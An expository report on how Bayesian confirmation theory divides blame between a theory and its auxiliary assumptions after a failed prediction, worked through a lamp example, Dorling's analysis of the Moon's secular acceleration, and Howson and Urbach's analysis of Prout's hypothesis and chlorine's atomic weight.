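# How Bayesians divide blame between a theory and its auxiliary assumptions after a failed prediction

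## Why a failed prediction does not say what was wrong

Duhem's problem is how to decide what to give up when a prediction that rested on several assumptions turns out false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem described it in a 1906 book. The American logician W. V. O. Quine extended the idea in 1951, so philosophers also call it the Quine–Duhem problem. An astronomer who finds a planet out of place can doubt the law of gravity or the list of known planets. Someone who sees an AI system fail a test they expected it to pass can doubt the expectation or the test.

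Bayesians represent degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them by a fixed rule, which lets them calculate how much to lower their confidence in each assumption. The amount depends partly on how credible the assumption was beforehand, but often more on how well the alternatives to it account for what happened.

### What Duhem claimed, and what Quine added

An astronomer cannot predict where Uranus will be next March from Newton's laws alone. Worrall, in *Philosophy of Science*, lists some of the other assumptions needed: the planet's mass, the number and masses of the other bodies in the solar system, and the amount by which light bends on entering the Earth's atmosphere. In this report, the core hypothesis, T, is the theory under test, and an auxiliary assumption, A, is an assumption added to T to derive a prediction. A real test has many auxiliaries, and A can stand for all of them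 or for the one in doubt. Whether an assumption is auxiliary depends on what is being tested. General relativity, for instance, is an auxiliary when astronomers use it to test ideas about dark matter.

Suppose that T and A together imply a prediction, but observers find a conflicting result, E. It follows only that T and A are not both true. Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a failed prediction in physics counts against a whole group of hypotheses, and that "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed".

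One of Duhem's examples shows that physicists can have a real choice about which assumption to reject. F. E. Neumann held that the vibrations in a ray of polarized light run parallel to its plane of polarization. Otto Wiener calculated that if Neumann was right, a beam reflected from glass at 45 degrees should combine with the incoming beam to make alternating dark and light bands. Wiener ran the experiment, saw no such bands, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But his calculation also assumed that the intensity of light measures the average kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré pointed out that a physicist who took intensity to measure potential energy instead could keep Neumann's hypothesis and accept Wiener's result.

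Similar failures can also have different causes. *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* (Gillies 1995) compares two problems with Newton's theory. Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, and John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier blamed the assumption that there was no further planet. Observers found Neptune in 1846, less than a degree from its predicted position. Mercury's orbit was also off, by about 41 seconds of arc per century, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody could find it. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the discrepancy, and this time Newton's theory itself had to be replaced.

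Quine (1951) made a stronger claim in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*. He argued that we test the whole of science against experience, logic included, and that "any statement can be held true come what may" if one changes enough elsewhere. For example, one can always dismiss a contrary observation as a hallucination. Some later writers concluded that evidence supplies no principle for dividing blame, and that scientists' interests or politics must settle the matter. Quine did not go that far, since he thought that people rightly prefer small changes and simple laws, though he called these preferences pragmatic.

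Duhem's point that no experiment conclusively refutes a single hypothesis does not imply the stronger claim that every hypothesis can be saved, as Joy (1979) argues in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*. Gillies adds that the group under test is large but limited. In his example, Adams and Le Verrier did not need to assume that bees make honey from nectar. Duhem himself thought that "good sense" would in time show which scientist had chosen badly, and that it would have been poor judgement to keep defending the particle theory of light after Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water than in air. But Duhem gave no rule for applying good sense.

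The philosopher Larry Laudan objected to Quine that a revision can be logically possible without being reasonable, and that ordinary principles of good reasoning rule out most logically possible revisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a serious reply on Quine's behalf, that those principles are themselves beliefs and so are open to revision like the rest. The reply applies to Bayesians, since they hold the rules of probability fixed, but it applies equally to every other way of weighing evidence. The astronomers who disagreed about Mercury were not disputing probability theory. In disputes like theirs, it is useful to note, as Worrall does, that a failed prediction gives good but never conclusive grounds for rejecting T if the auxiliaries are more likely to be true than T is.

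### Four combinations and a dark lamp

Bayesians turn "more likely" into a calculation by giving each hypothesis a probability, a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly a person expects it to be true. *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (Strevens 2012) explains this through betting. Someone whose probability for rain tomorrow is 0.5 will accept a bet on rain at anything up to even money. The person's probability before learning a result is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. Odds are sometimes easier to work with. They are the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.9 becomes odds of 9.

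The likelihood is the probability of the result if a given hypothesis, or combination of hypotheses, is true. A flat battery may be very improbable even though the likelihood of a dark lamp, if the battery is flat, is 1. T and A are independent when learning that one is true would not change the probability of the other. The probability that both are true is then the product of their probabilities.

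The two hypotheses, T and A, allow four combinations: both true, only T true, only A true, and both false. To apply Bayes's rule, the rule for revising probabilities after learning a result, a person multiplies the prior of each combination by the likelihood of the result in that combination. The likelihood is zero where T and A are both true, because together they ruled the result out. The person then divides each of the other three products by their total, so that the probabilities again sum to one. The posterior of T is then the probability of "only T true", and the posterior of A is the probability of "only A true".

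Suppose that, for a battery lamp, the theory T is that the battery is charged, and the auxiliary assumption A is that the bulb works. T and A are independent, with priors of 0.9 and 0.7. The owner presses the switch and the lamp stays dark, which is certain to happen unless T and A are both true.

| Combination | Prior | Likelihood of a dark lamp | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charged, bulb works | 0.63 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
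| Battery charged, bulb broken | 0.27 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Battery flat, bulb works | 0.07 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Battery flat, bulb broken | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

The products sum to 0.37, and 0.27 divided by 0.37 is 0.73. The probability that the battery is charged therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.73. The probability that the bulb works falls from 0.7 to 0.19, so the bulb gets most of the blame.

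The two posteriors add up to 0.92 rather than 1 because T and A can both be false. The remaining 0.08 is the probability that the battery is flat and the bulb is broken. The priors add up to 1.6 because T and A could also both have been true before the owner pressed the switch.

Both probabilities fell because the result ruled out the combination in which both hypotheses were true. T lost 0.63 of its 0.9, while the possibility of a flat battery lost nothing. A lost 0.63 of its 0.7, a much larger fraction. The odds on T went from 9 to 2.7, which is 9 times the 0.3 probability that the bulb was broken. The odds on A went from 2.33 to 0.233, which is 2.33 times the 0.1 probability that the battery was flat. So when the hypotheses are independent and every remaining combination makes the result certain, the odds on each hypothesis fall by a larger factor the more probable the other was.

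The result also makes the two hypotheses dependent, so learning about the bulb changes the probability that the battery is charged. If the owner tries the bulb in another lamp and it lights, the battery must be flat. If the bulb stays dark, the probability that the battery is charged returns to exactly 0.9, because the broken bulb is enough to explain the first lamp's failure. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must diagnose the patient whole, and not to a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart and look at each wheel. The lamp's owner can test the bulb separately, as a watchmaker would, provided that the second lamp works.

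### What decides the division

*Duhem's problem revisited* (Dietrich and Honenberger, 2018) uses Dorling's 1979 paper, a well-known Bayesian treatment of the problem, to show what such a calculation requires. One needs a prior for the theory T, a prior for the auxiliary assumptions A, and a likelihood for the result under each of the three combinations of T and A being true or false that the failed prediction doesn't rule out. Dorling also assumed that T and A are independent. If they aren't, one must also specify how they depend on each other.

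A theory and its auxiliaries are often probabilistically dependent. Strevens points out that an auxiliary has usually played a part in earlier tests of the same theory, so finding it false would also weaken the old evidence for T. The lamp's parts would be dependent if a winter in a damp shed might have ruined both. If the priors stay at 0.9 for the battery and 0.7 for the bulb, the probability that both are sound might rise to 0.67 and the probability that both are ruined to 0.07. With these figures, once the lamp fails to light, the probability that the battery is sound is 0.70 and the probability that the bulb is sound is only 0.09. The probability that both are ruined is 0.21, compared with 0.08 when the parts were independent.

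Changing the likelihoods can even move the blame from one part to the other while the priors stay the same. Suppose the lamp had given a dull orange glow instead of staying dark. T and A together predict full brightness, so this result excludes the same combination as before. But say that a bad battery with a good bulb produces a dull glow half the time, and that a bad bulb does so only one time in a hundred, whatever the state of the battery. The products of prior and likelihood are then 0.0027 for a bad bulb alone, 0.035 for a bad battery alone and 0.0003 for both. The probability that the battery is good falls from 0.9 to 0.07, and the probability that the bulb is good rises from 0.7 to 0.92, even though the prediction it helped to produce has failed.

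Sometimes people can measure the likelihoods. Dietrich and Honenberger adapt an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which a researcher expects a cell to be stained, but it looks unstained, and the researcher does not know which of two microscopes they are using. Trials with cells of known type could measure how often each microscope is wrong. In Dietrich and Honenberger's made-up data, one microscope shows 6 of 100 stained cells as unstained and the other shows 14, while both show nearly all the unstained cells correctly. The observation therefore cuts the odds that the cell is stained by a factor of at least 7 with either microscope, but provides very little evidence about which one the researcher used.

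A scientific theory is harder to treat this way. The philosopher Deborah Mayo asks how probable the tides would be if Newton's theory of gravity were false. "Newton's theory is false" covers every rival theory, including those nobody has thought of, so it is not a single hypothesis with its own consequences. The likelihood depends on which rivals one counts and how seriously one takes each. Mayo regards the resulting numbers as arbitrary, and Dietrich and Honenberger count this arbitrariness among the main weaknesses of the Bayesian approach. The complaint is fair against any single figure offered without reasons, but it has less force where a wide range of plausible figures leads to the same conclusion about where the blame lies.

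### The logical problem and the epistemic problem

Dietrich and Honenberger propose separating two problems that are both named after Duhem. In the logical problem, a person knows only that T and A together imply a prediction and that the prediction failed. This problem has no solution, because T and A play the same role in those two facts. In the epistemic problem, the person also has background knowledge about T, about A or about how the test was done, and that knowledge can justify suspecting one more than the other. The lamp example is an epistemic problem, because the 0.9, the 0.7 and the likelihoods all came from knowing something about batteries and bulbs. Even Strevens, who tried to isolate the blame due to the refutation alone, had to start from priors.

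A case from early genetics, discussed by the philosopher Lindley Darden, shows how background knowledge can help assign blame without a formula. In 1905 Lucien Cuénot reported crosses between yellow mice that each carried one factor for yellow and one for another colour. Mendel's theory predicted three yellow offspring for every one that was not yellow. Cuénot got about 2.55, and could not obtain a yellow mouse with two yellow factors. He suggested that germ cells carrying the yellow factor tended to combine with ones that lacked it. Thomas Hunt Morgan suggested that germ cells were never purely of one type. Both proposals changed the theory of inheritance. W. E. Castle and C. C. Little kept the theory and rejected an unstated auxiliary assumption, that all the offspring were equally likely to survive. They proposed that embryos with two yellow factors died. Cuénot's crosses had produced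 fewer young than usual, as one would expect if some embryos were dying. Neither of the other proposals gave any reason to expect this.

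## The Moon's acceleration and Dorling's calculation

Nineteenth-century astronomers, like Castle and Little later with the yellow mice, kept a theory and gave up an assumption that they had mostly left unstated. The theory was Newton's, and the problem was that the Moon seemed to be speeding up. The philosopher Jon Dorling based his 1979 treatment of Duhem's problem on this episode. It comes close to a controlled experiment because a mathematical oversight led astronomers to count the same observation first as a success for Newton and then, more than sixty years later, as a failure. One can therefore compare how much each judgment changed their beliefs.

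### How a triumph became a discrepancy

In the early 1690s Edmond Halley announced that, judging by records of ancient eclipses, the Moon now goes round the Earth faster than it used to. *Closing the Loop*, George Smith's history of how astronomers tested Newton's theory of gravity, puts the effect at roughly 10 seconds of arc in a century. The Moon is about 1,800 seconds wide, but the displacement grows with the square of the time, so over twenty centuries it comes to more than two widths of the Moon. The gravity of the Sun and the Earth seemed unable to produce this steady acceleration. Newton never mentioned it in the later editions of the *Principia*, and the mathematician Leonhard Euler took it as evidence that a thin fluid fills space.

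In 1787 Pierre-Simon Laplace explained the acceleration within Newton's theory. On average the Sun's gravity slightly weakens the Earth's pull on the Moon, and it does so more when the Earth's orbit is less circular. The other planets are slowly making that orbit rounder, so the Sun's effect is shrinking, which lets the Moon move a little closer to the Earth and circle it a little faster. Laplace's figure agreed with the observed one, and for the next few decades astronomers knew of no unexplained discrepancy in the motion of any planet or moon.

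John Couch Adams, whose work on Uranus had pointed to Neptune, reopened the question in 1853, when he called Laplace's explanation "essentially incomplete" in *On the Secular Variation of the Moon's Mean Motion*. Part of the Sun's pull acts along the Moon's path, speeding the Moon up in one part of the month and slowing it down in another. Laplace had assumed that these changes cancel out. They would if the Earth's orbit kept its shape, but the shape is changing, so they leave a small remainder that accumulates. Adams's first estimate reduced the calculated effect by 1.66 seconds of arc. Smith reports that after Adams worked out further terms, roughly half of Laplace's effect was gone.

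Some astronomers doubted Adams's mathematics, which was reasonable, since every prediction also assumes that its derivation is correct. According to *Adams*, a biographical chapter on the astronomer, his opponents offered several solutions that usually disagreed with each other, and he showed where each had gone wrong. An 1862 memoir, *On the Secular Acceleration of the Moon's Mean Motion*, reached precisely his result by a new method. This result left about half of the Moon's acceleration unexplained.

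The French astronomer Charles-Eugène Delaunay then suggested that tides were responsible. The Moon raises a bulge of water, friction keeps the bulge slightly out of line with the Moon, and the Moon's pull on it slows the Earth's rotation. Astronomers used that rotation as their clock, so if the days were growing longer, the Moon would seem to be speeding up. Immanuel Kant had proposed the same mechanism in 1754, but hardly anyone had noticed. By 1879 astronomers generally recognised it, according to George Darwin's *On the secular effects of tidal friction*. But by Smith's count, researchers needed six decades to verify that the tides were strong enough to account for the missing part.

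In this case T is the relevant part of Newtonian theory, A is the assumption that tidal friction is too weak to matter, and E is the observed acceleration, which is about twice what T and A together predict. Astronomers gave up A long before anyone could show that it was false, and few of them lost confidence in Newton's theory. This could look like dogmatism, and Dorling wanted to know whether it was.

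### The calculation of 1979

Dorling gave T a prior of 0.9 and A a prior of 0.6, and treated the two as independent. An astronomer with these priors is confident in Newton's theory and thinks it somewhat more likely than not that tidal friction is negligible.

He also needed the likelihood of the result under each combination, meaning the probability an astronomer would have given it before anyone had noticed the acceleration. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, explains how he chose these likelihoods. If A is false, something is disturbing the Earth's rotation by an unknown amount. He gave this disturbance a 1/20 chance of producing an acceleration in the right direction and within 10 per cent of the observed figure, whether or not T is true. If A is true and T is false, a rival theory must produce the acceleration by itself. Dorling guessed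 that theories that would produce such an effect accounted for only a fiftieth of the total probability of T's rivals. He gave these theories a 1/20 chance of getting the amount right, so the likelihood is 1/1000.

The table shows the calculation twice, once with Adams's mathematics and once with Laplace's. The two versions differ only in the first row. If Laplace had been right, T and A together would have made the observed figure certain.

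| Combination | Prior | Likelihood (Adams) | Product (Adams) | Likelihood (Laplace) | Product (Laplace) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.54 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 1/20 | 0.018 | 1/20 | 0.018 |
| T false, A true | 0.06 | 1/1000 | 0.00006 | 1/1000 | 0.00006 |
| T false, A false | 0.04 | 1/20 | 0.002 | 1/20 | 0.002 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.02006 | | 0.56006 |

With Adams's mathematics, the posterior of T is 0.018 divided by 0.02006, or 0.897. The posterior of A is 0.00006 divided by 0.02006, or 0.003. (*The Duhem Problem*, a thesis chapter that summarises the 1979 paper, gives 0.8976 for T, but these inputs yield 0.8973.) So the probability of the assumption about the tides falls from 0.6 to 0.003, while the probability of Newton's theory barely changes.

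With Laplace's mathematics, the probability of T rises to 0.996 and that of A to 0.964. Because T started close to 1, at 0.9, the size of its rise is clearer in odds. The supposed success raised the odds of T thirtyfold, from 9 to 271, while the failure lowered them by only 3 per cent, from 9 to 8.74. At these rates, it would take about 115 such failures, each involving a new auxiliary that could be blamed, to cancel one such success.

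The asymmetry comes from how strongly T and its rivals led an astronomer to expect the observed figure. On Laplace's mathematics, someone who was unsure about A would have given that figure a probability of 0.62 if they accepted T and about 0.02 if they rejected it. On Adams's mathematics, the two probabilities are 0.0200 and 0.0206. Newton's theory had lost a large advantage over its rivals, but they had gained almost none over it, because they had not led anyone to expect the acceleration either.

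The philosopher Imre Lakatos held that scientists may protect the central ideas of a research programme from failures as long as the programme also has some successes. Dorling's astronomer does this only by following Bayes's rule. Hartmann (2024), in *The Bayesian Research Programme in the Methodology of Science*, doubts that Lakatos would have been impressed. Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, objects that anyone who swaps the numbers given to T and A will reach the opposite verdict.

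### The simpler formulas of 1982

Dorling originally believed that the striking result depended on the numerical precision of the prediction and on T's prior probability being so much higher than A's. When he went back to the calculation, he found that the precision was irrelevant and that the difference in priors mattered much less than he had thought.

Let k be the likelihood of the result when A is false. Dorling set k at 1/20. Some of T's rivals would lead us to expect the result if A is true. Let r, the rivals' share, be the fraction of all the rivals' probability that belongs to these rivals. Dorling set r at 1/50. The likelihood of the result when A is true and T is false is then r × k.

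Learning the result multiplies the odds of T by the probability of the result if T is true, divided by its probability if T is false. If T is true, the result can occur only when A is false, so the first probability is k × P(not A). If T is false, the result can occur either way, so the second is r × k × P(A) + k × P(not A). Since k appears in every term, it cancels. Dividing what is left by P(not A) gives

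new odds of T = old odds of T / (1 + r × odds of A).

The same steps work for A. If A is true, the result can occur only when T is false, and its probability is r × k × P(not T). If A is false, its probability is k. Again k cancels, which leaves

new odds of A = r × P(not T) × old odds of A.

With the 1979 figures, the odds of A start at 1.5. The odds of T become 9 / 1.03, or 8.74, and the odds of A become 1/50 × 0.1 × 1.5, or 0.003. These are the same answers as before, calculated without using 1/20.

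The precision cancels because it made the result equally hard for T and its rivals to match. Suppose astronomers had known only the direction of the effect and its rough size, so that k was 1/2. Adams's correction would have lowered the odds of T by exactly the same factor. But Laplace's success would have multiplied those odds by less than 4 instead of 30, because T's rivals could much more easily have matched a vague result by luck. So precise predictions raise a theory's odds a great deal when they succeed, without lowering them correspondingly more when they fail.

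Two of the formulas' four assumptions are that T and A together exclude the result and that T and A are independent. Dorling thought that wording the auxiliary carefully could make the two independent in every realistic example he had looked at. He also reworded A to satisfy the first assumption. In 1979 A concerned only the tides, but winds or the growth of mountains might also alter the Earth's rotation, so the 1982 version covers every such influence. The posterior of 0.003 is therefore the probability that nothing was appreciably disturbing the Earth's rotation. It does not settle whether the tides were responsible, which took another six decades to establish.

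The third assumption is that, if A is false, the result is as probable on T as on its rivals. This is plausible for the Moon, since an unknown disturbance would outweigh most differences between theories of gravity. It fails in a case from magnetism, where a theory became more probable even though its prediction was wrong by a factor of two. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas devised an experiment to test whether magnetism comes from tiny electric currents circulating inside matter. The effect appeared, but it was off by that factor, and physicists could find no error or disturbance to explain the discrepancy. They had been almost certain that no unknown influence was present, with odds that Dorling puts at 1,000 to 1 or more. But if magnetism had nothing to do with circulating currents, they had little reason to expect an effect of roughly that size. If the probability of such a coincidence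 is 1 in 10,000, the odds of the theory rise about tenfold. Relativistic quantum mechanics later accounted for the missing factor.

The fourth assumption is that a rival which produces the effect gets the amount right only by chance. If a rival predicts the exact amount, its likelihood is 1 instead of 1/20, so it counts twenty times as heavily. An exact rival with 2 per cent of the rivals' probability would lower T's probability as much as rivals with 40 per cent that predicted only some acceleration. Precision therefore matters in a case like Mercury's, where general relativity gave the right figure.

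### What matters more than the priors

If T starts at 0.6 and A at 0.9, with r at 1/50, T falls only to 0.56, while A falls to 0.067. Most people would expect T to get most of the blame, since it started out less credible than A. Dorling thought the result would surprise most philosophers. He also thought the starting probabilities might describe the views of some astronomers of the time, who had doubts about Newton's theory and found it hard to believe that the tides could have so large an effect.

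The next table shows how these posteriors change with the rivals' share. The first pair of columns uses the original priors, and the second pair uses the reversed priors.

| r | T (prior 0.9) | A (prior 0.6) | T (prior 0.6) | A (prior 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 0.897 | 0.003 | 0.560 | 0.067 |
| 1/10 | 0.887 | 0.015 | 0.441 | 0.265 |
| 1/5 | 0.874 | 0.029 | 0.349 | 0.419 |
| 1/2 | 0.837 | 0.070 | 0.214 | 0.643 |
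| 1 | 0.783 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.783 |

In the bottom row, the result was to be expected under every rival. Both formulas then reduce to the rule from the lamp example, so the split depends only on the priors, and the hypothesis that was less probable beforehand loses more. With the original priors, T drops from 0.9 to 0.78 and A from 0.6 to 0.13.

Higher up the table, the priors matter less. With the reversed priors, both hypotheses end up at 0.375 when r is 1/6. If r is smaller, the auxiliary ends up less probable than the theory, although it started well ahead. How well the alternatives to each member of a refuted group account for the evidence matters far more than how probable the member was at the start. Dorling concluded that it is quite wrong to suppose that the most probable member generally loses the least probability.

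The prior of A still has some influence on T, because r is multiplied by the odds of A. Suppose that T starts at 0.9 and A at 0.99. Even with r at 1/50, T falls to 0.75 and A to 0.17. The drop from 0.9 to 0.75 cuts the odds of T from 9 to 3. Dorling preferred odds because large changes in them look small near the ends of the ordinary scale from 0 to 1.

*The Duhem Problem* quotes Dorling as saying that the 1979 paper was an attack on the "cavalier attitude" of Lakatos and others to refutations. He thought it rational to disregard refutations only under strict conditions, including that the probability of T is well above 1/2 and that no plausible rival readily explains the result.

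The later formulas show that these two conditions have different effects. The failure multiplies the odds of T by 1 / (1 + r × odds of A), which does not contain the prior of T. How far the failure lowers the odds of T therefore depends on the rivals and on how sure one was of A. A high prior is needed to go on believing T afterwards. If T had started at 0.3, with A at 0.6 and r at 1/50, it would have fallen only to 0.29, but an astronomer would still have had no good reason to rely on it.

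*The Duhem Problem* argues that the Bayesian method therefore fails scientists when they need it most, when two major theories compete. But the method still gives an answer then, as the bottom row of the table shows. That answer is less favorable to T and depends more on priors about which people may disagree.

### When the rivals expected the result

Dorling argued that defenders of Marx and Freud could not excuse failed predictions the way Newton's defenders had. On his reading, Marx predicted that workers' living standards under capitalism would fall over the long run, but they rose. A Marxist could blame an auxiliary assumption, such as the assumption that workers would gain no real power within the system. But Marx could not have predicted a revolution without being nearly certain of such assumptions. Dorling also thought rising living standards were more or less what one would have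 expected on rival accounts of capitalism.

For illustration, if T again starts at a probability of 0.9 and A at 0.99, but r is 1, T falls to 0.08 and A only to 0.91. With the same priors and r at 1/50, T fell only to 0.75.

Dorling probably overstated the case. Not all of Marx's contemporaries expected workers to prosper, and Thomas Malthus had argued that population growth would hold wages near subsistence. But even if only half of the rivals' probability belonged to theories that predicted rising living standards, the probability of T would still fall to 0.15. The exact share matters little because Marx was nearly certain of the auxiliaries.

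The example from Freud concerns a dream of white wolves, which Dorling attributes to Little Hans but which was actually the Wolf Man's. In Dorling's account, Freud inferred from the dream that the patient, as a small child, had seen his parents having sex in a particular position. The parents denied ever having tried it. Freud could reply that they had repressed the memory. But if the parents were honest and Freud was wrong, they would almost certainly deny it, so r was again close to 1.

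The assumption of independence is also harder to defend in this example, because repression is part of Freud's own theory, so someone who accepts the theory has more reason to doubt the parents' memory. Dorling answered that one could in principle state the conditions for repression without relying on the theory, by asking beforehand what these parents would be prepared to admit.

Dorling took these examples to show a general difference between the hard sciences and the social sciences, where he thought it was usually too easy to find a plausible rival theory that predicts the unexpected result. But the formulas are the same for every subject, so a physicist whose theory has such a rival is in the same position as Dorling's Marxist.

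### Whether one in fifty can be defended

Dorling estimated 1/50 by guessing how a typical astronomer of the mid-nineteenth century would have spread belief over the alternatives to Newton's theory, rather than by counting theories. Those alternatives included ones that nobody had thought of, and he considered 1/50 generous.

His main argument is physical. In most of the serious rivals, as in Newton's theory, the force between two bodies depended only on the distance between them. The equations of such a theory work equally well with time running backwards, so they should not make a moon speed up for ever. A very slow oscillation would still look like a steady acceleration over the twenty-five or so centuries that eclipse records cover, and Laplace's mechanism is such an oscillation, because the Earth's orbit will not go on becoming rounder indefinitely. But a rival close enough to Newton's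 theory to fit the planets would presumably have predicted much the same oscillation, and so would also have explained only about half of the observed acceleration.

Other theories did imply a lasting acceleration. If gravity takes time to travel, for instance, the Moon can speed up steadily. But these theories usually implied far too much acceleration. Laplace had shown that in an appealing class of them, the effect would be vastly too large unless gravity travelled enormously faster than light.

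Euler's fluid is the most awkward case for Dorling. A moon moving through a thin fluid slowly spirals inwards and orbits faster, so a rival theory with a distinguished supporter predicted the acceleration that astronomers observed. Smith notes that in the *Mécanique céleste* Laplace calculated the fluid's effect on the Moon and found it too small to detect. Astronomers of the 1850s therefore had some reason to give the idea little weight, though perhaps not as little as 2 per cent.

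It is also unclear whether the fluid counts against T at all. Smith points out that Newton's theory of gravity does not require every force on the Moon to be gravitational, and tidal friction is not. An astronomer could accept Newton's law and treat the fluid as one more disturbance. A should then be widened to rule out the fluid, so that A is false if the fluid exists. But Euler hoped the fluid would support a theory of vortices compatible with Newton's discoveries, and that theory does belong among the rivals to T. The size of r therefore depends partly on what one counts as part of T.

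The conclusion about the Moon does not require r to be as low as 1/50. With the original priors, the probability of T stays above 0.87 even if r is 1/5, ten times Dorling's estimate, and that of A falls to 0.03. The value of r matters more to an astronomer with the reversed priors, because an r of 1/5 would lower the probability of T from 0.6 to 0.35. To bring T below one half with the original priors, more than a quarter of the rivals' probability would have to belong to theories that predicted the exact amount of the acceleration. Euler could have chosen a density for the fluid that gave the observed figure, but this would not have been a prediction, because he would have adjusted the theory to fit the figure.

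## Chlorine's atomic weight and Howson and Urbach's calculation

In Dorling's example, astronomers could keep Newton's theory because its rivals gave little reason to expect the Moon's acceleration. In their 1989 book *Scientific Reasoning*, the philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach applied his method to a case where the rival view did give people reason to expect the result that contradicted the theory. The English doctor William Prout believed that atomic weights follow a simple rule, but the measured weight of chlorine did not fit it. Howson and Urbach calculated that Prout and his followers were reasonable to blame the measurement, although the rule later turned out to be false.

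### How 35.83 became 36

In 1815 Prout anonymously published tables in which the atomic weight of every element was a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's, and in 1816 he stated the rule explicitly. He also suggested that hydrogen might be the basic material of all the other elements, but here T refers only to the rule about weights.

*Elements and Atoms*, an annotated collection of historical papers, reprints Prout's calculation of chlorine's weight. Chemists had found that muriatic acid gas, now called hydrogen chloride, was 1.278 times as dense as air. Prout had already decided that the published densities of oxygen and nitrogen were slightly too low. He assumed that the figure for muriatic acid gas was too low in about the same proportion, and raised it to 1.2845. Because the gas contains equal volumes of chlorine and hydrogen, he doubled the figure and subtracted the density of hydrogen,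 0.0694. That left 2.5 for chlorine, or 36 times the density of hydrogen. Without the correction, the same steps give 35.83, the figure in Howson and Urbach's example.

Prout's only reason for the correction was that the experimenters had worked in a similar way, which the notes in *Elements and Atoms* call too weak a reason to change other people's data. According to *The Duhem Problem*, Prout and the Glasgow chemist Thomas Thomson also attributed boron's measured weight to experimental error. It was 0.829 on a scale where the rule required 0.875. Hydrogen weighs 0.125 on that scale, so the discrepancy was 0.37 of a hydrogen atom's weight, more than twice chlorine's 0.17.

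### The calculation of 1989

The auxiliary assumption A is that the measurement was accurate enough to rule out a true weight of 36. Howson and Urbach gave T a prior of 0.9 because Prout's followers strongly believed it. They gave A only 0.6 because chemists knew their samples contained impurities and that different measurements of the same element disagreed.

*The Bayesian approach*, a chapter in Alan Chalmers's textbook *What Is This Thing Called Science?*, gives Howson and Urbach's reasoning for the likelihood if only T is false. They supposed that atomic weights would then fall at random between the whole numbers, so an accurate measurement would have a 1 in 100 chance of ending in .83. Given this likelihood and the priors, their published posteriors imply that the other two likelihoods are 0.01 if both hypotheses are false and 0.02 if only A is false.

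| Combination | Prior | Likelihood of 35.83 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.0072 | 0.878 |
| T false, A true | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.0006 | 0.073 |
| T false, A false | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.0004 | 0.049 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.0082 | 1 |

The probability of Prout's rule falls only from 0.9 to 0.878, while the probability that the measurement was accurate falls from 0.6 to 0.073. Howson and Urbach then lowered the rule's prior probability to 0.7 and got posteriors of 0.65 for the rule and 0.21 for an accurate measurement. They concluded that the exact numbers matter little, since the rule is still probably true and the measurement probably inaccurate.

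### How much depends on a factor of two

As in Dorling's calculation, the overall size of the likelihoods cancels out, but it matters a great deal that one of them is twice as large as the others. Call this ratio f. If T is false, the result has the same probability whether or not A is true. If T is true, the result can occur only when A is false. So

new odds of T = old odds of T × f × P(not A).

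When f is 2 and P(not A) is 0.4, the odds of T fall by a fifth, from 9 to 7.2. If all the likelihoods are equal, f is 1 and the odds fall to 3.6 instead, a probability of 0.78. The next table shows the effect for several priors of T, with the prior of A always at 0.6.

| Prior of T | T after, f = 2 | A after, f = 2 | T after, f = 1 | A after, f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
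| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.51 |

If the prior probability of T is 0.7 and f is 1, the posterior probability of T is below one half. Howson and Urbach's check varied the prior of T but not f, even though their value for f kept the posterior above one half.

Dorling's formulas give the same 0.78 and 0.13 when the rivals' share, r, is 1. r should be 1 here because anyone who thinks atomic weights fall at random expects most not to be whole numbers. Unlike Newton's theory, Prout's rule had only the doubts about the measurement and the factor of two to protect it.

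f can reasonably be larger than 1, because if chlorine's true weight is 36, a faulty measurement will probably land near 36, and 35.83 is fairly near. How much this helps T depends on how large the errors could be. If all errors up to some limit are equally likely, f is 1 when the limit is half a hydrogen atom's weight in either direction, 2 when it is a quarter, and 2.5 when it is a fifth. When f is 2.5, the failed prediction leaves the probability of T unchanged at 0.9.

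So a factor of two is defensible for chlorine alone. But Prout and Thomson also needed an error of 0.37 to explain boron. If chlorine's error could have been equally large, f is at most 1.35, and the probability of T falls to 0.83. That is still high, but the more failures a chemist blames on large errors, the less each near miss supports the theory.

### Whether the measurements could support the rule

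Chalmers objects that Prout's evidence was the nearly whole atomic weights of other elements, which chemists had measured with the same techniques that almost nobody would still trust if Howson and Urbach's calculation were right. *The Duhem Problem* similarly argues that evidence good enough to support the rule should have been good enough to count heavily against it.

This is only partly right. Random errors blur a pattern of whole numbers and seldom create one, so rough measurements could show that weights cluster near whole numbers without being precise enough to exclude 36 for chlorine. The larger problem is that some of the pattern came from the rule itself, through the way Prout handled the measurements. For phosphorus he adopted 17.5, on a scale where hydrogen weighs 1.25, although some of his own experiments came nearer to 20. For calcium he had two published analyses and used the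 one that came closer to a multiple of hydrogen's weight. An error of 1 per cent in one of his figures for potassium could have put its weight anywhere from 39 to 41 times hydrogen's.

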